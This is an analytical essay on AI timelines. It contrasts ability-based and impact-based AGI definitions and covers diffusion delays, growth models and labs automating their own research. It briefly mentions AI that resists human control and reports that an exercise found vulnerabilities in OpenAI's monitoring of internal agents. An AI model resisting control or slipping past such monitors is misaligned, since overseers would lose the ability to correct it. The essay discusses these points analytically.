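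Sales to programmers might be enough for a while. As a rough guess, the world has 30 million programmers who cost an average of $60,000 a year, or $1.8 trillion in total. If AI companies earned a tenth of that, they would take in $180 billion a year. This would cover Anthropic's average commitments up to 2030, but not the whole industry's plans, since Amodei's figures imply computing costs of several trillion dollars a year by 2029 if building keeps tripling. By then, many other industries would have to be buying AI, or investors would have to be confident that they soon would. If investors lost that confidence, labs would have to pay for data centres out of growing sales, which *Finance and AI Timelines* argues would be much slower.

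The delay therefore depends heavily on when the ability would otherwise have arrived. Suppose computing power grows fourfold a year until the end of 2028, and slow adoption then cuts growth to twofold a year. The table gives the delay for different original arrival dates.

| Arrival without a slowdown | Delay in Whitfill and colleagues' model | Delay in *Agreements Have a Clock* |
| --- | --- | --- |
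| End of 2028 | None | None |
| End of 2029 | 1 year | 2 months |
| End of 2030 | 2 years | 8 months |
| End of 2032 | 4 years | 2.2 years |

This assumption about funding is quite pessimistic. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* quotes a comment estimating that a burst bubble might leave the models of 2031 with as little as a third of the computing power they would have in an optimistic projection. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a threefold reduction equals about 14 months of growth.

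Slow adoption probably can't reduce funding in time to do much to delay an ability that is only two years away, because labs have already ordered many of the chips. For an ability expected around 2030, a delay of several months to two years seems reasonable. For anything much later, the delay could be several years, especially if spending on chips stopped growing.

The delay from missing experience would vary more between kinds of work. Hospitals that kept AI out for three years might delay a good AI doctor by almost as long, without delaying AI programmers. Reed makes an exception for coding partly because an AI company can be its own customer. Labs can also have their models practise AI research every day, without waiting for anyone else to adopt them.

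## Milestones defined by ability and milestones defined by economic impact

AI doctors could arrive late while AI researchers arrive on time. Whether that counts as a longer timeline depends on the milestone being forecast. An AI system reaches a capability-based milestone when it can do a specified task, even if hardly anyone uses it. An impact-based milestone requires a change in the world, such as faster economic growth or the automation of a certain share of jobs. Several of the best-known definitions of advanced AI mix the two, which causes a lot of confusion.

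### The main definitions

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives two definitions. Under the first, AI is transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition is based on impact, since it requires the transition to happen.

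The second definition is more detailed, and AI can meet it in any of three ways:

- It is capable of doing all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to cause such a transition.
- It is capable of doing the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or over half of the world's wages, in 2016, for about what it would cost to employ people.
- It is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that itself becomes the main cause of such a transition.

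The condition about jobs is purely about ability, the one about weapons is about impact, and the one about scientists requires both. Karnofsky acknowledges that neither definition strictly implies the other.

Other researchers at Open Philanthropy defined milestones by economic growth rates. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) calls growth "explosive" if the world economy grows by more than 30% a year. At 30% it would double in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Davidson also reports that Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" for AI that "drives" growth to around 20% to 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra instead described it as AI "capable of causing" a tenfold acceleration. If every government banned such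 an AI on the day it was finished, it would still be transformative by Cotra's wording, but not by Davidson's version of it, because it would not have driven any growth.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines AGI by ability. His "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. His "Full AGI" would be able to do everything the human mind can, including coming up with new scientific theories. *A Definition of AGI* also uses an ability standard, "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

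The AI Futures Project, where Lifland and Kokotajlo work, uses two more demanding milestones. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a lab would choose over the best human team. The other is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks". Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which could be a higher bar. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, an earlier post that defines the term, includes a later clarification that excludes "narrow experience that's very specific to this job". Dwarkesh thinks workers are valuable in large part because they can pick up such experience. An AI could therefore meet the definition without having that ability.

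### "Can automate" and "has automated"

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay written after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that meeting this definition is "a property of the state of the world" rather than of the AI systems themselves, because how well AI does people's jobs depends on how far organisations have changed to use it. For example, societies won't let an AI run large medical experiments on people, so it can't do a medical researcher's whole job, however capable it is.

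They are right if "outperform" means doing better in real workplaces. But OpenAI could reply that a system outperforms people if it *would* do better once someone gave it the job. Both readings are natural, and they could imply dates many years apart.

What counts as "most economically valuable work" also changes as AI gets cheaper. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each worth $1. AI learns to do 80 of them better than people can, and competition cuts their price to five cents each. If customers buy the same amounts as before, the automated tasks are now worth $4 in total and the other 20 are still worth $20 in total. Measured by value, AI does 80% of the work at the old prices but only 17% at the new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly call humans a "moving target", since people will move to the work that AI hasn't taken over.

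Karnofsky avoids this problem by fixing the list of tasks as it stood in 2016. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* instead defines AGI as AI that "can cost-effectively replace humans" in over 95% of economic activity, including any jobs that people invent later. "Cost-effectively" is also ambiguous, because adoption friction may or may not count as part of the AI's cost. The AI that could do the imaginary insurer's whole job cost an eighth as much to run as the staff it would replace, but the insurer would have lost money by buying it if integration had cost $12 million.

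Dwarkesh defines AGI by ability, as "being able to completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs". Two paragraphs later, he predicts that by 2030 models "won't have automated all knowledge work" and that he will conclude they still aren't AGI. He also takes the lack of trillions in revenue as proof that his earlier definitions of AGI were too narrow.

That reasoning works if firms would start using such an AI almost immediately, as he expects. Someone who expects adoption to take ten years would expect an AI that meets his definition to earn fairly little at first. So by using revenue to test for AGI, Dwarkesh assumes he is right about diffusion. But he does have a good reason not to trust his own judgment of what models can do. He writes that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work.

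The blogger Scott Alexander separates the two kinds of milestone in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines AGI as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" and the "diffusion gap" as the time from that point until AI actually does at least half of those jobs. People can then disagree about when AGI will arrive or how long the gap will last without arguing over what AGI means.

### One invented future with many dates

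The table gives the year in which a single future reaches each milestone. The dates are all invented and assume that AI spreads fairly slowly through the economy.

| Year | What happens | Milestone reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | A model can do the thinking tasks that most people do | Minimal AGI |
| 2029 | A lab would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team | Superhuman AI Researcher |
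| 2031 | Models beat the top experts at nearly everything, leaving aside experience of a particular job | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 2032 | Models learn on the job well enough to do 95% of knowledge jobs | Dwarkesh's AGI, read as "can automate" |
| 2034 | With better robots, AI could do most paid work as cheaply as people, and wide use would speed up growth tenfold | OpenAI's AGI, read as ability; Karnofsky's condition about jobs; Cotra's "capable of causing" |
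| 2037 | AI does half of knowledge jobs | End of Alexander's diffusion gap |
| 2041 | AI does most paid work | OpenAI's AGI, read as impact |
| 2043 | AI does 95% of knowledge jobs | Dwarkesh's AGI, read as "has automated" |
| 2044 | The world economy grows by 25% in a year | Davidson's "drives" |

The first and last milestones are 16 years apart. Different readings of Dwarkesh's definition give dates 11 years apart, and the two wordings of Cotra's threshold give dates 10 years apart.

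Open Philanthropy's original definition is hard to place in the table. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) explains that the organisation forecasts when a transformation will be more or less "locked in", which could be long before most of it happens. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, whose eventual effects may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810. In the invented future, the transformation might be locked in by 2034 and mostly happen in the 2040s. But nobody in 2034 could be sure of that, just as nobody in 1810 could have measured the steam engine's effect on British productivity after 1850.

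Impact can also come before broad ability. Karnofsky points out that AI could transform the world while lacking many human abilities, for instance by greatly speeding up one important area of science. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to feel transformative effects long before AI is fully humanlike. The table would be just as consistent if a rather narrow AI raised growth in 2033, before any model could do 95% of knowledge jobs.

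### Why impact might matter more

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear milestone, because nobody could miss the explosion and the bomb soon helped to end the war. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be neither obvious nor immediately important. When o3 came out, the economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement.

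They imagine a model built like o3 but far more competent, which can find any web page it needs and run any code. Asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and beat everyone. The model would arguably meet many definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn new skills from experience without further training, and they think it would probably fail badly at many real jobs. They conclude that no level of ability will suddenly change the world, and that businesses and governments shouldn't change what they do because a company announces it has built AGI.

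Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes both. Proving theorems and writing novels are capabilities, but the AI can order materials and direct experiments only if someone gives it money and a laboratory. People can decide how much power to give AI, which is why the two write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed.

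This is a good argument against reorganising a company or a country because of a press release, but a weaker one against capability-based milestones in general. Economic growth also speeds up gradually, so a threshold of 30% a year is as arbitrary as any test score. Arbitrary thresholds can still be useful. For example, the law sets a minimum driving age even though nobody becomes a safe driver on a particular birthday.

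Narayanan and Kapoor write that impact-based definitions of AGI are "not useful for practical purposes", because we would find out whether AI had met them only after slow diffusion. They describe capability thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for impact, and plan to turn HAL, their project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system for such thresholds. They also want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train better and better successors, in case they are wrong to think that outside bottlenecks will limit it. So they object mainly to treating AGI as a single threshold, and want people to track more specific abilities.

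### Why ability can matter on its own

Some dangers can arise from a single user, without wide adoption. One example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures let a browser check, for instance, that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported on 28 July that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much faster attack on HAWK. Mathematicians had already proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the structure behind HAWK would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether this could be done. One copy of the model rejected the idea too early, and another made it work. The researcher had a background in theoretical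 computer science but not expertise in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

The attack cuts HAWK's effective key size in half. For the small version, HAWK-256, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion operations a second, that reduces the time from about 585 years to less than five minutes.

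The attack harmed nobody because nobody was using HAWK, and larger keys are still impractical to attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, points out that doubling the key sizes could in theory fix the weakness, although this would make HAWK less efficient. The attack doesn't work on Falcon, a related scheme that is closer to becoming a standard. The attack is evidence of what one person can do with a strong model and $100,000, but it wasn't a near-disaster.

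But the attack would have cost the same whether 5% or 95% of firms used AI. If HAWK had been in wide use and a criminal had found the weakness, slow diffusion would have made things worse, because the criminal would have needed access to only one model, while every bank and browser would have had to replace the scheme. Slow adoption can protect people's jobs, but it can also leave people exposed to an attack for longer.

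Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Anthropic did deploy the model, by giving it tools and published research, and that the standards process let people find the flaw before anyone relied on HAWK. They recommend this kind of resilience. That seems fair, but if use by one researcher at one company counts as deployment, then deployment can happen on the day a model is finished and won't show up in any survey of firms. Deployment in that sense has little to do with the process they expect to take decades.

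Human checking does slow some of this work. In the same report, Anthropic describes an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Someone attacking a real system could often check more easily, by trying the attack and seeing whether it worked.

Other dangers can arise when only one company has the AI. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a US lab trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This theft could happen before the model had any customers. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander writes that AI could plausibly become superintelligent in a lab before people let it control important systems.

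But he thinks the worst outcomes depend on diffusion as well as ability. The point at which humans could no longer stop a hostile AI probably requires either superhuman AI in wide use or far more powerful AI with some unknown amount of diffusion. He estimates a 50% chance that this point comes within ten years of AGI and a 25% chance that it comes within three, so it would be a mistake to rely on diffusion for safety, even though it affects how much time people have after AGI.

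### Which decisions need which date

Policy on jobs and taxes depends mostly on economic impact. If AI could do an accountant's work in 2032 but accountants kept their jobs until 2040, a government that started paying them unemployment benefits in 2032 would waste money. Income tax revenue also falls only when wages do. Governments can correct many of their mistakes because they get regular employment figures and can raise benefits when layoffs rise. They would need figures for individual occupations, since heavy job losses in one occupation could barely affect the national average.

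The need for security and for safeguards against losing control of AI depends on AI's abilities, and mistakes here are much harder to correct. A lab can't get stolen weights back by improving its security the following year. If an AI that resists human control could do serious damage from inside a lab, the lab needs safeguards before it trains the model, or at least before it lets the model work without supervision.

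In both cases, preparation takes time, so

*latest start = date of milestone − time needed to prepare*

The next table applies this to the invented future, with invented preparation times.

| Decision | Milestone | Preparation | Latest start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect model weights against foreign states | Superhuman AI Researcher, 2029 | 3 years | 2026 |
| Build safeguards against loss of control | Superhuman AI Researcher, 2029 | 2 years | 2027 |
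| Replace weak cryptography | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, 2031 | 8 years | 2023 |
| Expand support for office workers who lose their jobs | AI does half of knowledge jobs, 2037 | 5 years | 2032 |
| Shift taxes away from wages | AI does most paid work, 2041 | 6 years | 2035 |

The latest date for starting to replace cryptography has already passed, and HAWK suggests that waiting until AI beats the top experts at nearly everything would be too late anyway. The date for supporting office workers is also too late, because many of them would lose their jobs well before AI does half of the work. Even so, work on security and safeguards has to start years before work on jobs and taxes.

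Other decisions depend on the length of the gap between ability and impact. Narayanan and Kapoor think US export controls on AI chips can't widen America's lead over China by more than a few months, which matters little if AI's effects take decades. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra argues that a six-month lead could be decisive if it translated into a lead of centuries in weapons technology.

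Cotra proposes measuring how fast AI's effects come by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, a field makes in each calendar year. She imagines that in 2028 AI can automate all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft. If those fields then made 50 years of progress per calendar year, the world would change enormously within a few years, but if they made only 1.2, AI would be just another useful invention. The measure is based on impact, but a high score doesn't require most firms to adopt AI. A few laboratories and factories with very good AI could produce a dangerous new weapon while nearly every office in the country had yet to adopt it.

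### The same facts with timelines a decade apart

Two forecasters could agree with every row of the invented future, including what models will be able to do in each year and when people will lose their jobs, and still seem to disagree strongly about when AGI will arrive. If someone asked them at the end of 2026, one might say 2032 and the other 2043, because the first takes Dwarkesh's definition to mean "can automate" and the second takes it to mean "has automated". A journalist would probably describe the first as a believer in short timelines and the second as a sceptic.

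One person can also give different dates for the two kinds of milestone. Alexander gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034 and a 50% chance that the diffusion gap is less than ten years. He would therefore say that AI *could* do most knowledge work by about 2034, but might say that it *will* do half of it by about 2044, although adding two medians gives only a rough answer. His most likely scenario is faster, with AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s.

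Definitions can shift forecasts even further than this. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Answers also differed greatly depending on whether respondents were asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in what year it would reach a given probability. Many respondents probably hadn't thought much about either question, so we shouldn't read the whole 69-year difference as an estimate of how long diffusion takes.

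Cotra thinks people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to have a milder version of it in mind. She also suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but don't expect AI to transform the world for a very long time. Their short timelines may make them sound as if they agree with people who are extremely worried.

It would help if forecasters gave two dates, one for ability and one for impact. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to be able to do most paid work in 2030 and to be doing it by 2041, while another expects the ability in 2039 and the impact in 2041. If they gave only the impact date, they would appear to agree. They could agree on when a tax reform is needed, but they would disagree by nine years about when labs need to be secure. If the labs followed the second forecaster and the first turned out to be right, model weights could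 be stolen long before anyone had planned to protect them.

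## How long economic growth could trail behind ability

The economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect a long gap between AI's ability and its economic impact. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they say they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. But they call growth above 10% a year in advanced economies "extremely unlikely" over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

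US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a period that included the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

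### Turning a gain in output into a growth rate

Suppose AI will eventually double what an economy can produce. The amount this adds to growth each year depends on how long the doubling takes:

*added growth = (final output / initial output)^(1/years) − 1*

| Years until the full gain arrives | Growth added by a doubling | Growth added by a tenfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15% a year | 58% a year |
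| 10 | 7% a year | 26% a year |
| 20 | 3.5% a year | 12% a year |
| 30 | 2.3% a year | 8% a year |

Two people could therefore agree that AI will double output but expect growth rates that differ fourfold, because one thinks the doubling will take five years and the other thinks it will take 20.

Moll and Imas recommend first forecasting how rich we will be, then working out the growth rate that implies. If we expect to be twice as rich in 15 years, we should forecast total growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% would make us ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Ordinary growth of 2% would raise output by 35% in 15 years anyway. A forecast that output will double may sound sceptical, but it still implies a big effect from AI, which would have to make the economy about 50% larger than it would otherwise have been.

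### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they think must all hold for AI to bring double-digit growth. Only one of these, fast automation, is mainly about diffusion.

| Assumption | Would it still matter if every firm adopted AI at once? |
| --- | --- |
| Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy | Much less, though physical work would still need robots |
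| People keep spending heavily on what AI automates | Yes |
| Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | Yes |
| AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value | Yes, and perhaps more, since more systems would depend on AI |
| AI automates research, so technology improves explosively | Yes, although firms would use the new technology sooner |

Each product counts towards GDP growth roughly in proportion to its share of spending. If the goods that AI makes take 40% of spending and their output grows by 30% a year, they add 12 percentage points to growth. If competition makes them so cheap that they take only 10% of spending, the same output growth adds 3 percentage points. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to a "relational sector", where part of the value comes from the person who provides the service. Instant adoption of AI would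 only make this shift happen sooner.

The assumption about buyers is related to an old worry about automation, which Imas raises in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* by quoting the writer Martin Ford, who argues that the people who live on wages also buy the products. This seems more like a temporary problem than a permanent limit, because the owners of the machines would get the income instead and could spend or invest it, and governments could tax and redistribute some of it. But job losses could come much faster than new tax laws. Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), complains that few economists ask what people would want the extra productivity for.

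If each of the five assumptions had an independent 70% chance of holding (an invented figure), the chance that all five hold would be about 17%. If instant adoption made fast automation certain, that chance would rise only to 24%. The true chance could be higher, because an AI good enough to automate most work would probably be good at research too.

Requiring all five is also too strict. Cyber attacks would have to do enormous damage to cancel out 10% growth. AI does not necessarily have to transform research either. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) discusses two other routes to explosive growth: a rapidly growing workforce of AI systems and a temporary boost while automation spreads.

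### The limit set by work that AI doesn't do

Suppose 100 workers do 100 tasks, one each, and every product needs all 100 tasks in fixed proportions. AI then takes over 50 of the tasks at no cost. If the 50 workers it replaces stay at home, output doesn't rise at all, because the other tasks still have one worker each. If they all retrain, every remaining task has two workers and output doubles. It can't rise further, however good the AI is at its own 50 tasks:

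*maximum output = initial output / (1 − share of labour automated)*

Real economies are more flexible than this. Economists usually measure flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when tasks must come in fixed proportions and rises as it gets easier to replace one task with more of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set it at 0.3 and call the scarce tasks "weak links". In their model, if machines did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only 18%. Unlimited software would add about 2% or less.

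The 18% is a gain in level, and it assumes nothing else changes. We can use the same model to see what happens if the economy adjusts.

| After AI takes over all cognitive work | Rise in output |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing else changes | 18% |
| The replaced workers all move to the remaining human work | 48% |
| Firms also double their other machines and buildings | 138% |

Most of the gain comes from moving people and building things, which takes years even if every office installs the AI on the same day. The second row also roughly matches what Moll and Imas's baseline requires over 15 years. It makes the generous assumption that former lawyers are as good at plumbing and nursing as the people who already do those jobs.

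These results depend heavily on the elasticity, which economists have to estimate from older technologies. With no adjustment, the 18% gain becomes 50% if the elasticity is 0.5, and output more than triples if it is 0.75. At an elasticity of one, the gain is infinite. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model with an elasticity of one, in which automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. The article acknowledges that this assumption rules out bottlenecks.

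Even if bottlenecks keep growth low at first, it could speed up later. In the formula for fixed proportions, going from 50% to 51% automation raises output by 2%, going from 90% to 91% raises it by 11%, and going from 98% to 99% doubles it. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) also treats production as a long list of necessary tasks and finds that growth speeds up as automation gets cheaper. An economy could automate much of its work over decades of ordinary growth, then grow much faster as it automated the last few tasks. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows again.

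### Why others expect double digits

According to Moll and Imas, Amodei says AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach 30% or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

A standard textbook theory, the Solow model, can produce such numbers. Normally, each extra machine adds less than the one before, because the economy runs out of people to operate it. If machines can do the people's work too, this limit disappears. In the simplest case, where machines do everything,

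*growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out each year*

Suppose people invest 20% of output in machines, and 5% of machines wear out each year. If a dollar of machines produces 33 cents of output a year, the economy grows by 1.6%. If it produces a whole dollar, the economy grows by 15%, the top of Amodei's range, even if technology stops improving. But computer chips go out of date quickly, and if 15% of the machines need replacing each year, growth falls to 5%.

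Saving matters just as much. In economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's model, automation leads to annual growth of either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). How quickly firms adopt AI does not explain that difference.

Moll and Imas accept this theory and say nothing in it keeps growth below 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth models often predict explosive growth by default once AI can replace people at most or all tasks, even when investment is delayed. The economists who doubt explosive growth mainly question whether AI will be doing nearly everything within 15 years, or whether people will keep spending on what it does.

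Even Charles Jones, who does much of the work on weak links, has a scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he supposes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. However, the version of Jones's scenario that he and Tonetti published in March starts with growth of 4.2%, well above actual US growth. In their other scenario, automation continues at its historical pace, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth didn't speed up.

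Some of the people in this dispute have bet on it. In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). Moll and Ho lose if US output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At these odds, betting on such growth is worthwhile for anyone who puts its chance above 20%, so MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen needn't think it likely. The result also won't show whether 4% or 12% was the better forecast.

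### What economists forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, as well as AI experts, forecasters with very good track records and members of the public, for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The survey described three levels of AI ability that the world might reach by 2030. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the "rapid" scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, but people didn't have to be using AI for that work.

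On average, the economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61%, including 14% for rapid progress. Yet their median forecast for economic growth from 2025 to 2029 was 2.5% a year. That is barely above the recent average of 2.4%, though higher than most official forecasts. Their reasons for not expecting faster growth included slow adoption, an ageing population and the long record of steady growth.

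| Economists' median forecast of yearly growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% |

The forecast for 2025 to 2029 is weak evidence about diffusion, because the abilities in the scenarios might not arrive until the end of 2030. The forecast for 2045 to 2049 is more surprising, because AI in the rapid scenario would by then have been better than people at most work for at least 14 years, yet the economists still expected growth of only 3.5%. They may expect adoption to take several decades, or bottlenecks to remain after it, or a boom to come and go in the 2030s, which might not show up in the survey because it covered only these two periods.

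The AI experts were more optimistic, but less than we might expect. Their overall forecast for the late 2020s was also 2.5%, and they expected 5.3% for 2045 to 2049 if AI progress was rapid. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Coey (2026) similarly thinks, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, that the dispute is largely about how much weak links constrain growth. The mathematical results of 2026 should therefore have changed the economists' growth forecasts very little, even if they made rapid progress look much more likely.

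Tyler Cowen forecasts less growth than Moll and Imas, although he called o3 AGI. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he estimates that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point. He stresses that this is "very much a guess" and doesn't come from pessimism about the models. He expects industries that are slow to use AI, such as government, to become a larger share of the economy, as slow-improving industries have in the past. He also expects people to become the bottleneck. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs will depend on how fast regulators can approve them.

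An extra half a percentage point of annual growth for 30 years would make the economy about 16% larger, close to Jones and Tonetti's 18%. Cowen writes that compounding would make the world very different in a few decades, but a 16% larger economy doesn't sound very different. Either half a point is too low or, quite possibly, GDP leaves out much of what he expects to change. If AI gave people ten more years of healthy life, for example, GDP would count only part of the benefit.

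### What low growth in 2030 would show

Suppose that in 2028 AI becomes able to double the economy's output, and 2% of the economy already uses it in the way needed to achieve that. Use then follows an S-curve, and output rises in proportion to use. The table shows how much AI would add to growth if bottlenecks caused no further delay.

| Time to go from 10% to 90% adoption | Added to growth in 2030 | Most added in any year | When |
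| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 5.6 points | 16 points | around 2032 |
| 10 years | 1.6 points | 8 points | around 2036 |
| 20 years | 0.6 points | 4 points | around 2044 |

Growth peaks about four, eight or 16 years after the ability arrives. If adoption takes 20 years, which is within the usual range for past innovations, an AI that will double the economy adds only about half a percentage point to growth in 2030. Cowen guesses the same figure, so we couldn't tell from 2030 growth data whether he was right about the long run or had only described the first few years of a much larger boost.

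We can use the survey to estimate how much low growth should lower our confidence that AI progress has been rapid. Economists thought growth around 2030 would most likely fall between 0.7% and 4.6% overall, and between 1.2% and 6.4% if AI progress was rapid. If we treat both ranges as bell curves, growth of 2.5% would lower the chance that progress had been rapid from 14% to roughly 9%. The drop is small because the ranges overlap so much. A recession or a change in immigration could easily move growth by more than AI does.

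Low growth in 2030 would still count against some forecasts. Anyone who expected AI to do nearly all work by 2028 and firms to adopt it within two or three years would have been wrong about at least one of the two. They couldn't tell which from the growth figure alone. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports an argument by Imas and co-authors that the timing of AI's economic effects may depend on when it can do individual tasks well and when it can coordinate work within a firm. If by 2030 AI could do individual tasks, and passed nearly every test of them, but couldn't coordinate work, growth might be low because of that missing ability.

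High growth would be much more informative. If the US economy grew by 10% in 2030 and was not recovering from a slump, that growth would be hard to explain unless AI could do a very large share of the work and firms were already using it.

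## Automating AI research without waiting for the wider economy

An AI company could automate most of its own research while US economic growth stayed close to 2%, because nobody else has to adopt its models first. METR examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that AI was probably already speeding up the company's progress a great deal.

### Why AI companies adopt AI so easily

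Most of the frictions that slow AI adoption at a hospital or an insurer barely exist at an AI lab. The lab doesn't have to buy the model or send its files to an outside supplier. Its researchers know the model's weaknesses because they trained it, and much of their work is code and experiment logs that a model can read. If a model keeps failing at a research task, the lab can train the next one on that task without waiting for customers to share their data.

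A lab also gains a lot from small improvements. A tool that cut Anthropic's bill for research computing and infrastructure by 10% would have saved the company almost $1 billion in the first half of 2026.

Labs also have stronger models than their customers do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that labs use something like 10,000 times more computing power with their models than the public can. That is a very rough number from a social media post, but even a much smaller advantage would matter. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a model can be helping to build its successor while the newest public model is still from the previous generation.

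AI could take over every research job at the leading labs without noticeably changing the results of national surveys of AI use. If those labs employ 10,000 researchers, that is about 0.006% of American workers.

Even AI labs face some obstacles to using research agents. Chips that run the agents can't serve paying customers, and somebody has to supervise the agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a three-week exercise by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems. Labs may therefore start using agents before they can supervise them properly, whereas a bank's compliance department would probably make the bank wait.

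### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team of about two and a half full-time equivalents worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use. They didn't try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

In its 5 November report, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Brinsa, most, but not all, of the team agreed with this conclusion.

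The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
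| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |

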